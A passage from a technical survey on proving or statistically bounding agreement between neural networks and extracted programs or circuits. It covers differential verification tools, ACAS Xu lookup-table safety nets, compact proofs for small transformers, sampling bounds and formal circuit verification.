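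The method works best when the two networks are shallow and have similar weights. On networks that classify rice grains, difference tracking often made proofs over a hundred times as fast when the absolute weight differences added up to less than 20. The speedup shrank as that sum grew, and it was smaller with four hidden layers than with two.

Later work has mostly widened the range of questions. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) extends VeryDiff's zonotopes from equivalence to robustness over a whole input space. Its small example again compares a network with its own copy, and the computed difference is exactly 0. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) verifies relational properties, which include equivalence, by splitting a problem and bounding each part. *SimCert* (2026) certifies compressed networks with probabilities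 instead of worst-case bounds, and criticises earlier differential tools for not diagnosing why a proof fails.

### Methods that don't pair neurons

Mixed-integer programming and path enumeration don't need matching neurons, so they can compare networks of different shapes. A mixed-integer encoding gives each ReLU a switch t that is 0 or 1. If the input z lies between l and u, the output y has to satisfy

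y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ut and y ≤ z − l(1 − t).

These conditions force y = 0 when t = 0 and y = z when t = 1. The solver then searches for the largest difference between the outputs. The result is exact apart from rounding, but each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases the solver may have to check.

Geometric path enumeration, the method used in the 2021 tool by Teuber and colleagues, splits the input region until both networks are linear on each piece. The difference between the networks is then also linear on each piece, so its maximum there can be found with a linear program.

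Path enumeration is awkward for nearly identical networks. N has its second switch along the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, and N′ has its second switch along 1.02x₁ + 0.99x₂ = 1. These lines cross at (⅓, ⅔) and cut the square into four pieces, two of which are thin slivers. In larger networks, such slivers multiply the work and can make the solver's rounding errors significant. Teuber and colleagues recommend the tools of Paulsen and colleagues for networks whose weights have only been shortened.

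### Putting a program on one side

An extracted program can replace one of the networks once someone has translated it into constraints. Suppose the program for exclusive-or on the unit square came from samples that contained nothing near (1, 1):

```python
def P(x1, x2):
    s = x1 + x2
    if s <= 1:
        return s
    return 1
```

An assignment becomes an equation, here s = x₁ + x₂. If a program assigns to the same variable twice, each assignment needs a new name, so `s = s + 1` becomes s₂ = s₁ + 1. A branch becomes a choice between two sets of conditions:

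(s ≤ 1 and y = s) or (s > 1 and y = 1).

A loop with a fixed number of iterations becomes that many copies of its body. A lookup table becomes a set of alternatives, one for each entry, such as "i = 3 and y = 0.7".

Each of the program's two paths gives a region to check and a formula to compare with the network. The results for ε = 0.05 and the network N′ are as follows.

| Region | P returns | N′ − P | Result |
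|---|---|---|---|
| s ≤ 1 | s | between −0.05 and 0.02 | proved |
| s > 1 | 1 | −1.01 at (1, 1) | counterexample |

In the region s ≤ 1, the difference is Δ − 2·ReLU(s + Δ − 1), where Δ is 0.02x₁ − 0.01x₂ as before. Since s is at most 1, the ReLU's input is at most Δ, which is at most 0.02. So −2·ReLU(s + Δ − 1) lies between −0.04 and 0, and Δ lies between −0.01 and 0.02, which gives the bounds in the table.

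In the other region, the solver returns the input (1, 1), on which N′ gives −0.01 and the program gives 1. The failed branch shows where to repair the program. Changing the program's last line to `return 2 - s` reduces the error in that region to at most 0.02 and keeps the proof for s ≤ 1 valid.

The region s ≤ 1 is a triangle. A solver or path enumeration can add this condition directly. Interval methods usually work on boxes, so they have to cover the triangle with many boxes and check both formulas on any box that crosses the line s = 1. With the repaired program, the two formulas nearly agree close to the line, so small enough boxes pass. If a program jumps from 0 to 1 at a boundary, a box that crosses the jump can't pass for any ε below ½, however small the box is.

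The number of paths can also grow quickly. Twenty if-statements in a row allow up to 2²⁰ paths, though often most of them are impossible, as with ReLUs.

### Without matching layers

ReluDiff and NeuroDiff both need two networks of the same structure, but a program usually has no layers. VeryDiff requires the same number of layers but allows their widths to differ by padding the narrower layer with zeros. Teuber and colleagues state in their 2021 paper that the differential approach doesn't work for networks with different structures.

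The difference can still be bounded when the two networks' layers can't be paired. Xiang and Shao computed such bounds between ACAS Xu networks with six hidden layers and compressed versions with two. Mixed-integer programming and path enumeration don't use the layers of one network to analyse the other. Without the pairing, the bounds are less precise, and one has to split the problem into smaller cases to tighten them.

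Even equal layers are not enough if the neurons in them compute different things. Write z for x₁ + x₂ − 1. On the unit square, N returns z + 1 − 2·ReLU(z). The program `1 - abs(z)` computes the same function, and one natural way to write it with ReLUs is

1 − ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z).

Both versions have one hidden layer with two ReLUs. Their difference is z − ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), which is always 0. But zonotopes approximate ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) with separate error variables that don't cancel, so the calculated bounds on the difference are −0.5 and 0.5. Splitting the square along z = 0 makes every ReLU stable, and the calculated difference is then 0.

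Judging by VeryDiff's results with and without difference tracking, how much this matters depends mainly on the number of inputs. With five inputs, the tool did almost as well without difference tracking, but with 784 it lost over nine tenths of its proofs. A missing match is therefore a minor problem for a program with few inputs, but it may well prevent a proof for one that reads images.

Rewriting the program to follow the network can sometimes restore the match. Since |z| = 2·ReLU(z) − z, the program `1 - abs(z)` can be written as z + 1 − 2·ReLU(z), which pairs exactly with N. An extraction method that records which neuron each line came from would make this much easier.

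### Networks and the tables they replace

Lookup tables are a special case. The program returns a constant within each cell of the table, and subtracting a constant from a range loses no precision. An ordinary verifier that bounds the network's output on each cell is therefore enough, but the number of cells makes this difficult.

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are the best-studied example. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that in simulation they performed as well as the lookup table they approximate. But simulation can miss rare failures, such as the collisions Bak and Tran later found.

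*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attempt to compare a network with its table by proof. The developers fixed the speeds of both aircraft and divided the remaining inputs into 304,000 boxes, using the table's values as boundaries. For each box, a verifier checked whether all the advice the network could give was consistent with the table. The developers ran DeepPoly first because it is fast, then used the solvers Reluplex and Planet on the boxes it left undecided. The two best networks agreed with the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8%.

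So neither network is equivalent to its table. To handle this, the developers built a small extra table, which they call a safety net, containing the original table's entries for every box that failed or remained undecided. The finished system checks the safety net first and runs the network only if it finds nothing there, so it agrees with the original table by construction. The safety nets took up 162 and 39 kilobytes, compared with over 100 megabytes for the networks.

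Christensen and colleagues replaced the boxes with a check of every grid point for two simplified open-source systems, one that advises on turning and one that advises on climbing and descending. Networks with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units matched at least 97% of the original tables' entries, and a smaller table stores the rest. Together, the network and smaller table take up almost a thousand times less space than the original for turning, and more than ten times less for climbing and descending.

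A proof for a box covers every input inside it, but the grid check covers inputs between grid points only if the system first rounds them to grid points, as in Jia and Rinard's experiment.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) instead compresses the tables themselves into decision diagrams, which makes sense if the network's only purpose was to save memory.

A safety net would also work for an extracted program. Wherever the proof fails, we could add a case that returns the network's answer. But each case makes the program longer, and readers learn little from a program that is mostly exceptions.

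### Rewriting instead of bounding

All these methods calculate with numbers, and the largest networks they compare have a few thousand ReLUs. Emerge, the rewriting tool from *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, handles much larger models because it does little numerical calculation. It compares two implementations that share the same weights, one from Hugging Face Transformers, a library of reference implementations, and the other from vLLM, which is built for speed.

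Emerge starts by matching the inputs and weights of the two graphs of operations. In the GPT-2 example, one library stores a weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped, which Emerge detects by comparing the values. If the same operation receives matching inputs in both graphs, its outputs must also match, so Emerge can merge large parts of the graphs without further work.

Where the operations differ, Emerge runs both implementations and looks for intermediate results that agree to within a tolerance of 0.01. It turns each match into a general rule and checks the rule before using it. For example, an SMT solver can prove that cutting a row of numbers into blocks of 512 is the same as cutting it into three equal parts if the row has 3 × 512 numbers.

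Other rules have no proof. vLLM computes attention in a single compiled routine that a solver can't analyse, so Emerge tests the rule for attention on random inputs. A verdict of "equivalent" is a proof only if a solver or a person has proved every rule it depends on. In the GPT-2 example, Emerge checked at least two of the rules with random tests. Emerge is still useful for finding errors. It detected 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new problems that the developers confirmed.

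Rewriting could also prove that N equals `1 - abs(x1 + x2 - 1)` on the unit square, in two steps and without splitting. The rule |z| = 2·ReLU(z) − z turns the program into x₁ + x₂ − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The leading x₁ + x₂ can then be replaced by ReLU(x₁ + x₂), because it is never negative on the unit square. The same steps fail for N′ because 1.02x₁ does not equal x₁, so no valid rule can replace one with the other. Trained weights are rarely exact, so for most extracted programs one still has to bound the difference.

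## Bounding how often network and program disagree

When the network and the program differ on some inputs, one can still try to show that they differ rarely by bounding the disagreement rate p under a stated distribution of inputs. One can do this by testing both functions on random inputs or by calculating from the network's weights.

### What a clean sample proves

Draw n inputs independently from the distribution and run N and P on each. Every draw has a chance of 1 − p of showing agreement, so the chance of n agreements in a row is

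(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn).

If the program and the network disagree on a random input with probability p, the chance that n independent draws show no disagreement is at most e^(−pn). This is below 5% whenever p is above 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. After n draws with no disagreement, statisticians therefore say that p is at most 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, `return x1 or x2` differs from the exclusive-or network on one of the four inputs, and the chance that eleven random draws all miss that input is 0.75¹¹, or about 4%.

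If the sample contains mismatches, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the largest p that would produce that many or fewer at least 5% of the time. For large n, one mismatch raises the bound to about 4.7/n, two to about 6.3/n, and ten to about 17/n.

Reducing the chance of a misleading clean run from 5% to one in a billion only raises the bound from 3/n to 20.7/n. A very small bound takes many draws, because halving it requires twice as many. After a million clean draws, p is below 3 in a million with 95% confidence, but about 3.4 billion of the 32¹⁰ strings of length ten over 32 tokens could still be mismatches. Pushing the bound below a single string would take three times as many draws as there are strings, so checking each string once would be less work.

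The sample also has to be fresh, because agreement is expected on inputs used to extract the program. Testing several programs on one sample weakens the bound too, since each bad program might match the network on the whole sample by chance. With twenty candidates, the chance that any program with a disagreement rate above p matches on all n inputs is at most 20·e^(−pn), so the bound for a program that does match is 6/n instead of 3/n.

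### Adversaries and changed inputs

Suppose the two inputs of the exclusive-or network come from sensors that are both on in one reading out of a million. The program `return x1 or x2` then disagrees with the network on one reading in a million, and it has a 90% chance of passing a test on 100,000 readings. If someone moves the sensors and both are then on half the time, the disagreement rate rises to one half, although neither function has changed.

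In general, if the disagreement rate under the old distribution is p, and no input is more than c times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one, the new disagreement rate is at most c·p. Here c is 500,000, so the bound is exactly one half. The rule helps if the distribution shifts slightly, but it gives no bound if the new distribution includes inputs the old one never produced.

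In the extreme case, an adversary who knows one input on which the network and program disagree can submit it every time. A developer could also plant such an input. If a network misbehaves only on a secret string of ten tokens, a million random strings have about a one-in-a-billion chance of including it.

### Proving the rate from the weights

A bound calculated from the weights covers every input and doesn't depend on chance. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) calculates such bounds for small transformers that output the largest of K numbers. In the main experiment, K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million inputs. The transformer has one attention head and no feed-forward layer.

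The extracted program is `return max(x)`. Since this is also the task, the network's accuracy is its rate of agreement with the program, and proving an accuracy of at least b proves a disagreement rate of at most 1 − b. (For a program that makes mistakes, one would use its outputs as the labels.)

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the domain. The networks' average accuracy over all inputs was 99.92%, or about 13,000 mismatches per network.

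Each proof consists of a calculation and a theorem. The calculation turns the weights into a number, and the theorem is that, for any weights, the network's accuracy is at least this number. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. A wrong idea about how the network works can't make the theorem false, but it usually makes the number low.

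### How the network finds the maximum

Multiplying out the weight matrices gives three tables of 64 × 64 numbers. Write q for the last number in the sequence. The score of answer t is

score(t) = Σᵢ αᵢ·C[xᵢ, t] + D[q, t], where αᵢ = e^A[q, xᵢ] / Σⱼ e^A[q, xⱼ].

Table A determines how much attention each number gets, C determines what the network adds to the scores when it attends to a number, and D is the direct effect of the last number. This description omits two smaller tables for the effect of position. Deleting the one that affects attention barely changes average accuracy.

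The tables show a simple algorithm.

- Attention grows with the size of the number and hardly depends on q. Each step up adds about 1.24 to the entry in A, which multiplies the attention weight by e^1.24 ≈ 3.4.
- C copies. For numbers above about 6, the entry C[x, x] is the largest in its row, and on average the other entries are 21.7 lower.
- The entries of D are small, at around 2.5.

So the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. Judging by the averages, it might fail on the sequence 30, 30, 30, 31, where 31 gets 53% of the attention and the three 30s share 47%. Copying then favors 31 over 30 by only about 0.07 × 21.7 ≈ 1.5, which the direct table could cancel.

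### From sixteen million sequences to 179,000 cases

The first shortcut relies only on the form of the score. Fix the last number q, the maximum m and a wrong answer t. Let g(x) be the amount by which attending to x favours t over m, with the direct effect included:

g(x) = C[x, t] − C[x, m] + D[q, t] − D[q, m].

The attention weights add up to 1, so the lead of t over m is the weighted average of g over the sequence. Multiplying by the positive sum of the exponentials doesn't change its sign. With w(x) = e^A[q, x], the network therefore prefers m to t on the sequence a, b, m, q exactly when

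S(a, b) = w(a)g(a) + w(b)g(b) + w(m)g(m) + w(q)g(q) < 0.

Now compare this sequence with a, a, m, q and b, b, m, q. Adding up the terms shows that

S(a, b) = ½S(a, a) + ½S(b, b).

If the network is correct on both sequences with a repeated number, both terms on the right-hand side are negative, so S(a, b) is negative too. We therefore only have to check sequences made up of the maximum, the last number and copies of one other number. For four positions, this leaves about 179,000 cases.

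If 20 values of the repeated number pass for some m and q, then all 20² = 400 pairs of those values are safe in each of three arrangements, which proves 1,200 sequences correct. Since position has a small effect, Gross and colleagues also have to assume the worst order and position. The proof doesn't count a sequence if this assumption fails or if only one of a and b passes, even though the network may be right on it. These omissions reduce the proved accuracy to 95.31%.

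The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size v, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. In the table below, k is the sequence length and d is the length of the network's internal vectors.

| Proof | Cost grows like | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| brute force | v^(k+1)·k·d | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| cubic | v³k² | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
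| sub-cubic without the averaging trick | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| simplified attention table | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2²² | 67.5% |
| simplified attention and direct tables | v²k² + vd² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| cheapest treatment of the attention table | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and it also handles longer sequences. It proved an average accuracy of 94.1% for the largest of 5 numbers, 91.4% for 10, and 88.4% for 20. For 20 numbers, the proof took under two minutes, whereas brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations.

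### Shorter proofs need more understanding

A sub-cubic proof can't go through every combination of m, q and a third number, so it has to treat many combinations together. The algorithm helps here because a number ten below the maximum gets only about four millionths of the maximum's attention weight, so what the network copies from it hardly matters. The proof can group all sufficiently small numbers and assume that the network copies from them whatever does the most harm.

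Numbers close to the maximum don't fit into such a group, and the proof counts sequences that contain them as errors. If it counts every sequence with another number within five of the maximum as an error, it can't establish an accuracy above 72%, however good the network is.

The proof also separates C from D. It takes the worst value of D over all q and adds that to C, instead of adding C[m, t] and D[q, t] for every m and q. This saves a factor of v but combines values that may never occur together.

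The averaging trick reduces the error that comes from minimizing terms separately. Suppose one wants a lower bound on f(x, y) + g(y, z) without checking every combination of x, y and z. Let f be 0 for y = 1 and 10 for y = 2, and let g be 10 for y = 1 and 0 for y = 2, give or take 0.1 depending on z. The true minimum is 9.9, but the separate minima add up to −0.1, because f uses y = 1 and g uses y = 2. The trick moves the average of g for each y over to f before minimizing. The new f is then 10 for both values of y, and what remains of g is at least −0.1, so the separate minima add up to 9.9. This works because g depends mostly on y, which one only learns by studying the network. The trick raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

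Another simplification is possible because attention hardly depends on q. The attention table is nearly a single column multiplied by a single row, so 128 numbers describe it almost as well as its 4,096 entries. This column-times-row component is about 620 times as strong as the next one. The proof calculates with the simpler table and bounds the effect of the remainder. This saves no operations for networks this small, but it makes the number of operations needed to handle attention grow more slowly with the vocabulary.

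Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, made up of brute force, the cubic proof, and 100 combinations of such choices. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. For a fixed type of proof, the bound tended to be tighter for networks whose attention table was closer to a column times a row, so a more accurate explanation gave a better bound at the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations by both accuracy and simplicity.

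These bounds on the disagreement rate are loose. A test of 10,000 random sequences would find about 8 mismatches and bound the rate at 0.14% with 95% confidence, while the cubic proof bounds it at 4.7%. But the proof identifies which sequences it covers, so a user can check whether a particular input is among them, and an adversary looking for a mismatch has to search the rest. Gross and colleagues point out that bounds for separate groups of inputs also give a bound for any other distribution over the same sequences. They calculated everything in floating point and left the gap between floating-point and real numbers to future work.

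### Why small unexplained errors compound

The attention table is a product of four weight matrices. Simplifying the finished table introduces only a small error. When Gross and colleagues instead simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy they could prove was trivial.

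As a rough calculation, suppose the unexplained part of each matrix consists of entries of size δ with random signs. An entry in the product of all four is a sum over 32³ = 32,768 paths, each contributing δ⁴ or −δ⁴. Most contributions cancel, so the sum is typically about √32,768 ≈ 181 times δ⁴. A worst-case bound has to allow for all the signs being the same, which gives 32,768 times δ⁴. After only three multiplications, the bound is about 181 times the typical size, and every further matrix of this size multiplies the gap by about 5.7.

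Multiplying out the matrices would show that the errors cancel, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that work. If the errors had a known structure, the proof could use it. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists for why noise cancels in a neural network. If so, compact proofs for deep networks would be hard to find even with a good understanding of the algorithm.

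### Networks that learn group operations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a task where researchers disagreed about the network's algorithm. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and performing two rearrangements x and y one after the other gives a third. The network receives x and y and must output the result, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. It has one hidden layer of ReLUs.

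*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had explained such networks as turning rearrangements into matrices and multiplying them, but did not explain how the ReLUs do this. Stander and colleagues later proposed a different algorithm, based on subsets of rearrangements that a neuron responds to in the same way. Wu and colleagues found a structure that accounts for both observations. In the simplest case, it involves five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, which each rearrangement permutes. The network has a neuron for every ordered pair of points. Undoing x and y from a candidate answer z leaves a rearrangement that moves none of the points if z is right. The neurons lower the score of z when a point has moved to another point's place, so the right answer gets the highest score.

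The proof goes through an idealised network that follows this description exactly.

1. Build the idealised network from the weights and the explanation.
2. Calculate its margin. The idealised scores depend only on the rearrangement left after undoing x and y, so the margin is the same for all 14,400 inputs and a single run is enough.
3. For each input, bound how far the real network's scores are from the idealised ones.
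4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than this distance allows for. By the argument of the margin lemma, the real network is right on all of them.

With m neurons and a group of size G, brute force takes on the order of mG³ operations, and this proof takes on the order of mG². In practice, brute force took 2.20 seconds and the proof took 0.75 seconds.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The proof gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of them, but the average was 50.4% because the bound was usually close to either 100% or 0%. In many of the failed cases, they found that the network did deviate from the explanation. Some networks lacked neurons for certain pairs of points, and in others the neurons didn't share a common direction along which to compare the points. Among the 55 networks without either defect, the average bound was 91.7%. A proof based on Stander and colleagues'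 explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network.

All 100 networks answered every input correctly, so a bound of 0% gives no information about their accuracy. It doesn't refute the explanation either, since the proof built from it may rest on needlessly pessimistic assumptions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this about their own proof for the earlier explanation. A high bound is much stronger evidence, because the theorem holds regardless of how anyone arrived at it.

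### Automatic proofs and estimates

Someone had to write each of these proofs by hand for a particular kind of network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this the main obstacle to larger models and outlines how one could in principle build a proof from a crosscoder, a model trained to describe a network's internal vectors at several layers with one shared set of features. The proof would bound the error layer by layer:

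error after layer l ≤ Kₗ · (error after layer l − 1) + new error in layer l.

Kₗ is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. The error bound compounds here too. If every layer has a constant of 2 and adds an error of 0.001, the bound after ten layers is 1.023.

Another option, which Gross and colleagues suggest to get around compounding, is to give up the guarantee and estimate how errors typically combine. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) addresses the related problem of estimating a network's average output from its weights. An MLP is a network of fully connected layers, and "random" means it is untrained.

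Such averages are relevant because the disagreement rate is one. The average squared difference between N and P also bounds how often they are far apart:

Pr[ |N(x) − P(x)| > ε ] ≤ (average of (N(x) − P(x))²) / ε².

If the average squared difference is one millionth, the outputs differ by more than 0.5 on at most four inputs in a million. But an estimate of the average gives only an estimate of this bound. The paper leaves trained networks and networks chosen by an adversary as open problems, and suggests that both may require information about how the weights were produced. Even for random networks, it is unknown whether the approach can match sampling on very deep networks. For now, sampling is the practical way to estimate a trained network's disagreement rate.

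### Checking the program part by part

Sampling can also compare the internal steps of the network and the program. *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal et al., 2024) divides the network into parts and the program into the same number of steps. A function αᵢ translates the network's internal vector after part i into the symbols the program uses, and γᵢ translates symbols back into a vector. The description of the network must satisfy four axioms, each with probability at least 1 − ε on a random input.

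| Axiom | What to run | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | the program's first i steps | the network's vector after part i, translated into symbols |
| 2. Component equivalence | only step i, on the network's translated vector after part i − 1 | the network's vector after part i, translated into symbols |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | the program's first i steps, then the rest of the network | the network's final output |
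| 4. Component replaceability | the network with only part i replaced by step i | the network's final output |

The untidy exclusive-or network N′ satisfies all four if its final output is rounded. The program first computes the bits "at least one input is 1" and "both inputs are 1", then returns 1 if only the first bit is 1. The network's first part is its pair of ReLUs, and α₁ turns each ReLU's output into 1 if it is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

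| x₁, x₂ | ReLU values in N′ | Translated | Program's bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.99, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1.02, 0.02 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2.01, 1.01 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the other direction, γ₁ turns the bits 00 into the vector (0, 0), 10 into (1, 0) and 11 into (2, 1). The rest of the network subtracts twice the second value from the first, which gives the correct outputs 0, 1 and 0. These checks cover the whole domain {0, 1}², so here the axioms hold with ε = 0 and the result is a proof.

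The second axiom doesn't guarantee the first with the same ε, because different steps can fail on different inputs. But if every step is right on the network's own vectors for some input, the program and the network match throughout on that input. The chance that at least one of n steps fails is at most nε, so the two agree on at least a fraction 1 − nε of inputs. These errors only add, whereas the matrix errors in the compact proofs multiplied. Palumbo and colleagues note that Nanda and colleagues, in a well-known analysis of a network for modular addition, gave evidence for something like the second and fourth axioms but none for the first and third, and so didn't test how errors combine.

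### A transformer that solves 2-SAT

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has up to five variables and ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₁", which must all hold at once. The network was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

The first layer acts as a parser. At the second variable of each clause, it attends mainly to the clause's two variables and stores the clause at that position. The second layer reads the stored clauses and evaluates the formula under different assignments of true and false to the variables. At most 32 assignments are possible. Palumbo and colleagues couldn't tell from the attention patterns how the second layer does this, so they fitted decision trees to describe it.

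There can be up to 10²⁰ formulas of this form, far too many to check. Palumbo and colleagues used the Clopper-Pearson method to estimate ε for each axiom on a separate test set of 80,000 formulas. Even a component that matches the network on every one of them gets an upper bound of 0.0000374, or about 3/n. For the final output, a program that solved every formula correctly would get a much higher bound, because it would disagree with the network on the roughly 0.24% of formulas that the network gets wrong.

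These checks are more informative than comparing outputs alone, because a program that gets the right answers by a different method will usually fail them. They are still statistical evidence, since each bound holds with 95% confidence and only for formulas from the test distribution. Two components and four axioms give eight bounds, and the chance that all eight hold is only guaranteed to be at least 60%.

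A component with few possible inputs could be proved correct by checking them all. The parser's vector for each clause depends mainly on the clause's two variables, whether each is negated, and the clause's position, which gives 1,000 cases. Checking these would be enough if the vector depended on nothing else, but softmax never gives a token exactly zero attention, so earlier clauses also affect the vector slightly. A proof would have to bound their influence.

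## Proofs through circuits, surrogates and replaced parts

People rarely compare a program extracted from a large network with the whole network. They compare it with the circuit that seems to carry out the behaviour in question or, if a solver can't handle the circuit, with a surrogate for the circuit. A claim about the network then depends on up to three links: network to circuit, circuit to surrogate, and surrogate to program.

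### One sampled link

Add a third unit to the exclusive-or network:

F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Removing the third unit, that is, fixing its output at 0, leaves the clean network N as a circuit. N equals `x1 xor x2` on {0, 1}². But on (1, 1) the third unit adds 1, so F returns 1 there and computes "or". Suppose someone compares F with its circuit on only three inputs.

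| Link | Inputs covered | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| F to circuit | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) | test | same output on all three |
| circuit to program | all of {0, 1}² | proof | equal |

Both results are correct, yet F doesn't compute exclusive-or. The chain supports a conclusion only for the three inputs that both links cover.

If a proof shows that the circuit and the program agree on all of D, but the network is compared with the circuit only on random inputs from D, the conclusion about the network is empirical, however large the sample. Testing the network against the circuit gives the same matches and mismatches as testing it against the program. The proof still holds for the circuit, but it adds nothing to what a direct test shows about the network. With or without it, a thousand random inputs without a mismatch bound the disagreement rate at 0.3% with 95% confidence.

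The circuit's output also depends on the constants that replace the removed parts, so a claim about a circuit has to include them. Fixing the third unit at ¼, its average over the four inputs, gives outputs of 0.25, 1.25, 1.25 and 0.25, which lead to the same decisions as exclusive-or. Fixing it at 1 gives 1, 2, 2 and 1, so the answer is always 1.

### Circuits that fail on fresh prompts

*Towards Verifiable Transformers*, a preprint by the independent researcher Neel Somani, covers three settings. The word "verified" applies to all three, but the differences between them matter more.

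| Setting | What the proof is about | Domain |
|---|---|---|
| direct verification | a circuit in a small trained model | 128 inputs for each of two tasks |
| surrogate | an outside stand-in for a circuit | short sequences over a few symbols |
| verified distillation | a circuit with a program installed as its attention mechanism | 1,280 prompts |

For direct verification, Somani trained a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. It had to close a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark and a bracket with the right kind of bracket. The circuits he extracted have three and six edges, where an edge is a connection that carries one component's output to another. He proved four properties of each:

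- the circuit and the program choose the same answer on all 128 inputs;
- changes to the input that are irrelevant to the task don't change the choice;
- deleting any edge changes the choice on at least one input;
- the choice survives small shifts in the last internal vector.

The proofs depended on a design that suits solvers. When Somani retrained the model with the same architecture, the verifier could not decide the last property for 64 of the 128 inputs in each task. The model normalised its internal vectors with a function made of linear pieces, and a small shift could cross from one piece to another. He found no input on which the choice changed, and a version without normalisation passed for every shift size he tried.

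He then moved to a model the size of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. It used sparsemax, a piecewise linear replacement for softmax, and a piecewise linear activation function. He also removed all 25 normalisation steps through further training, which raised the loss on web text by only 0.0087.

Somani looked for circuits in three rounds. In each round, he chose circuits using one set of prompts and then tested them once on a fresh set. He then added the fresh prompts to the set he used to choose the next circuits.

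| Round | Prompts for choosing | Fresh prompts | Quote circuit passed | Bracket circuit passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| C | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The bracket circuit in round A made no mistakes on the 256 prompts used to choose it, but its error rate on 256 fresh prompts was 3.5%. A test with no mistakes on the fresh prompts would have bounded its error rate at about 1.2%. Agreement on development data is therefore weak evidence of agreement on new prompts.

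In round C, the quote circuit had 17 edges and failed on one prompt. The bracket circuit passed every test, but it had grown to 340 edges and used all 144 attention heads. A circuit that keeps every head is hardly simpler than the model, and even with no failures in 512 tests, the error rate could still be about 0.6%.

Both tasks need the same algorithm, which finds the opening mark and copies its type. Somani concludes that the difference in circuit size comes from how this model distributes the computation, not from the difficulty of the task. That seems right, though he studied only one model at this scale.

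### Proving that a circuit matches its network

The link from network to circuit can also be proved. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for image networks over continuous regions of inputs. They feed the same input to the full network and to a copy with the non-circuit parts fixed at 0, and treat the pair as one larger network, like a miter in chip design. The verifier α,β-CROWN then has to prove that the two scores for the correct answer never differ by more than a tolerance.

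The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and tries to remove one part at a time. It keeps a removal only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit stays within the tolerance. The verifier's main search can take up to 45 seconds per attempt. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues also ran the circuit search with a test on a few images instead of a proof.

Each circuit's region consists of three images of the same class and every image within a given radius of one of them. The radius is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. The table gives averages over at least 100 such groups of three images for each network.

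| Network | Radius | Tolerance | Size of tested circuit | Tested circuits within tolerance everywhere | Size of proved circuit | Time for proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| digits (layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons) | 0.01 | 2 | 12.6 neurons | 19.2% | 15.8 neurons | 612 s |
| small photographs (72 filters) | 0.015 | 2 | 16.5 filters | 46.5% | 19.2 filters | 2,971 s |
| traffic signs (48 filters) | 0.001 | 5 | 28.9 filters | 27.6% | 29.6 filters | 991 s |
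| runway position (8 filters) | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 filters | 9.5% | 6.8 filters | 180 s |

The runway network predicts a number instead of a class, so its tolerance applies to that number. The searches without a proof took less than a third of a second on average.

Most of the tested circuits fail somewhere in the region, even though the changes to the images are almost invisible. But the test was weak because it used only the three unchanged images. Testing on altered images as well might have caught many of these failures. A proof guarantees that no failure remains in the region, and the proven circuit usually needs only a few more neurons or filters.

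These guarantees are local: each circuit's proof covers only inputs near three images, and another three images get another circuit. Widening the region also makes the circuits larger and so less useful as explanations. When Hadad and colleagues increased the radius for digits from 0.01 to 0.05, the average circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 neurons, which is most of the network.

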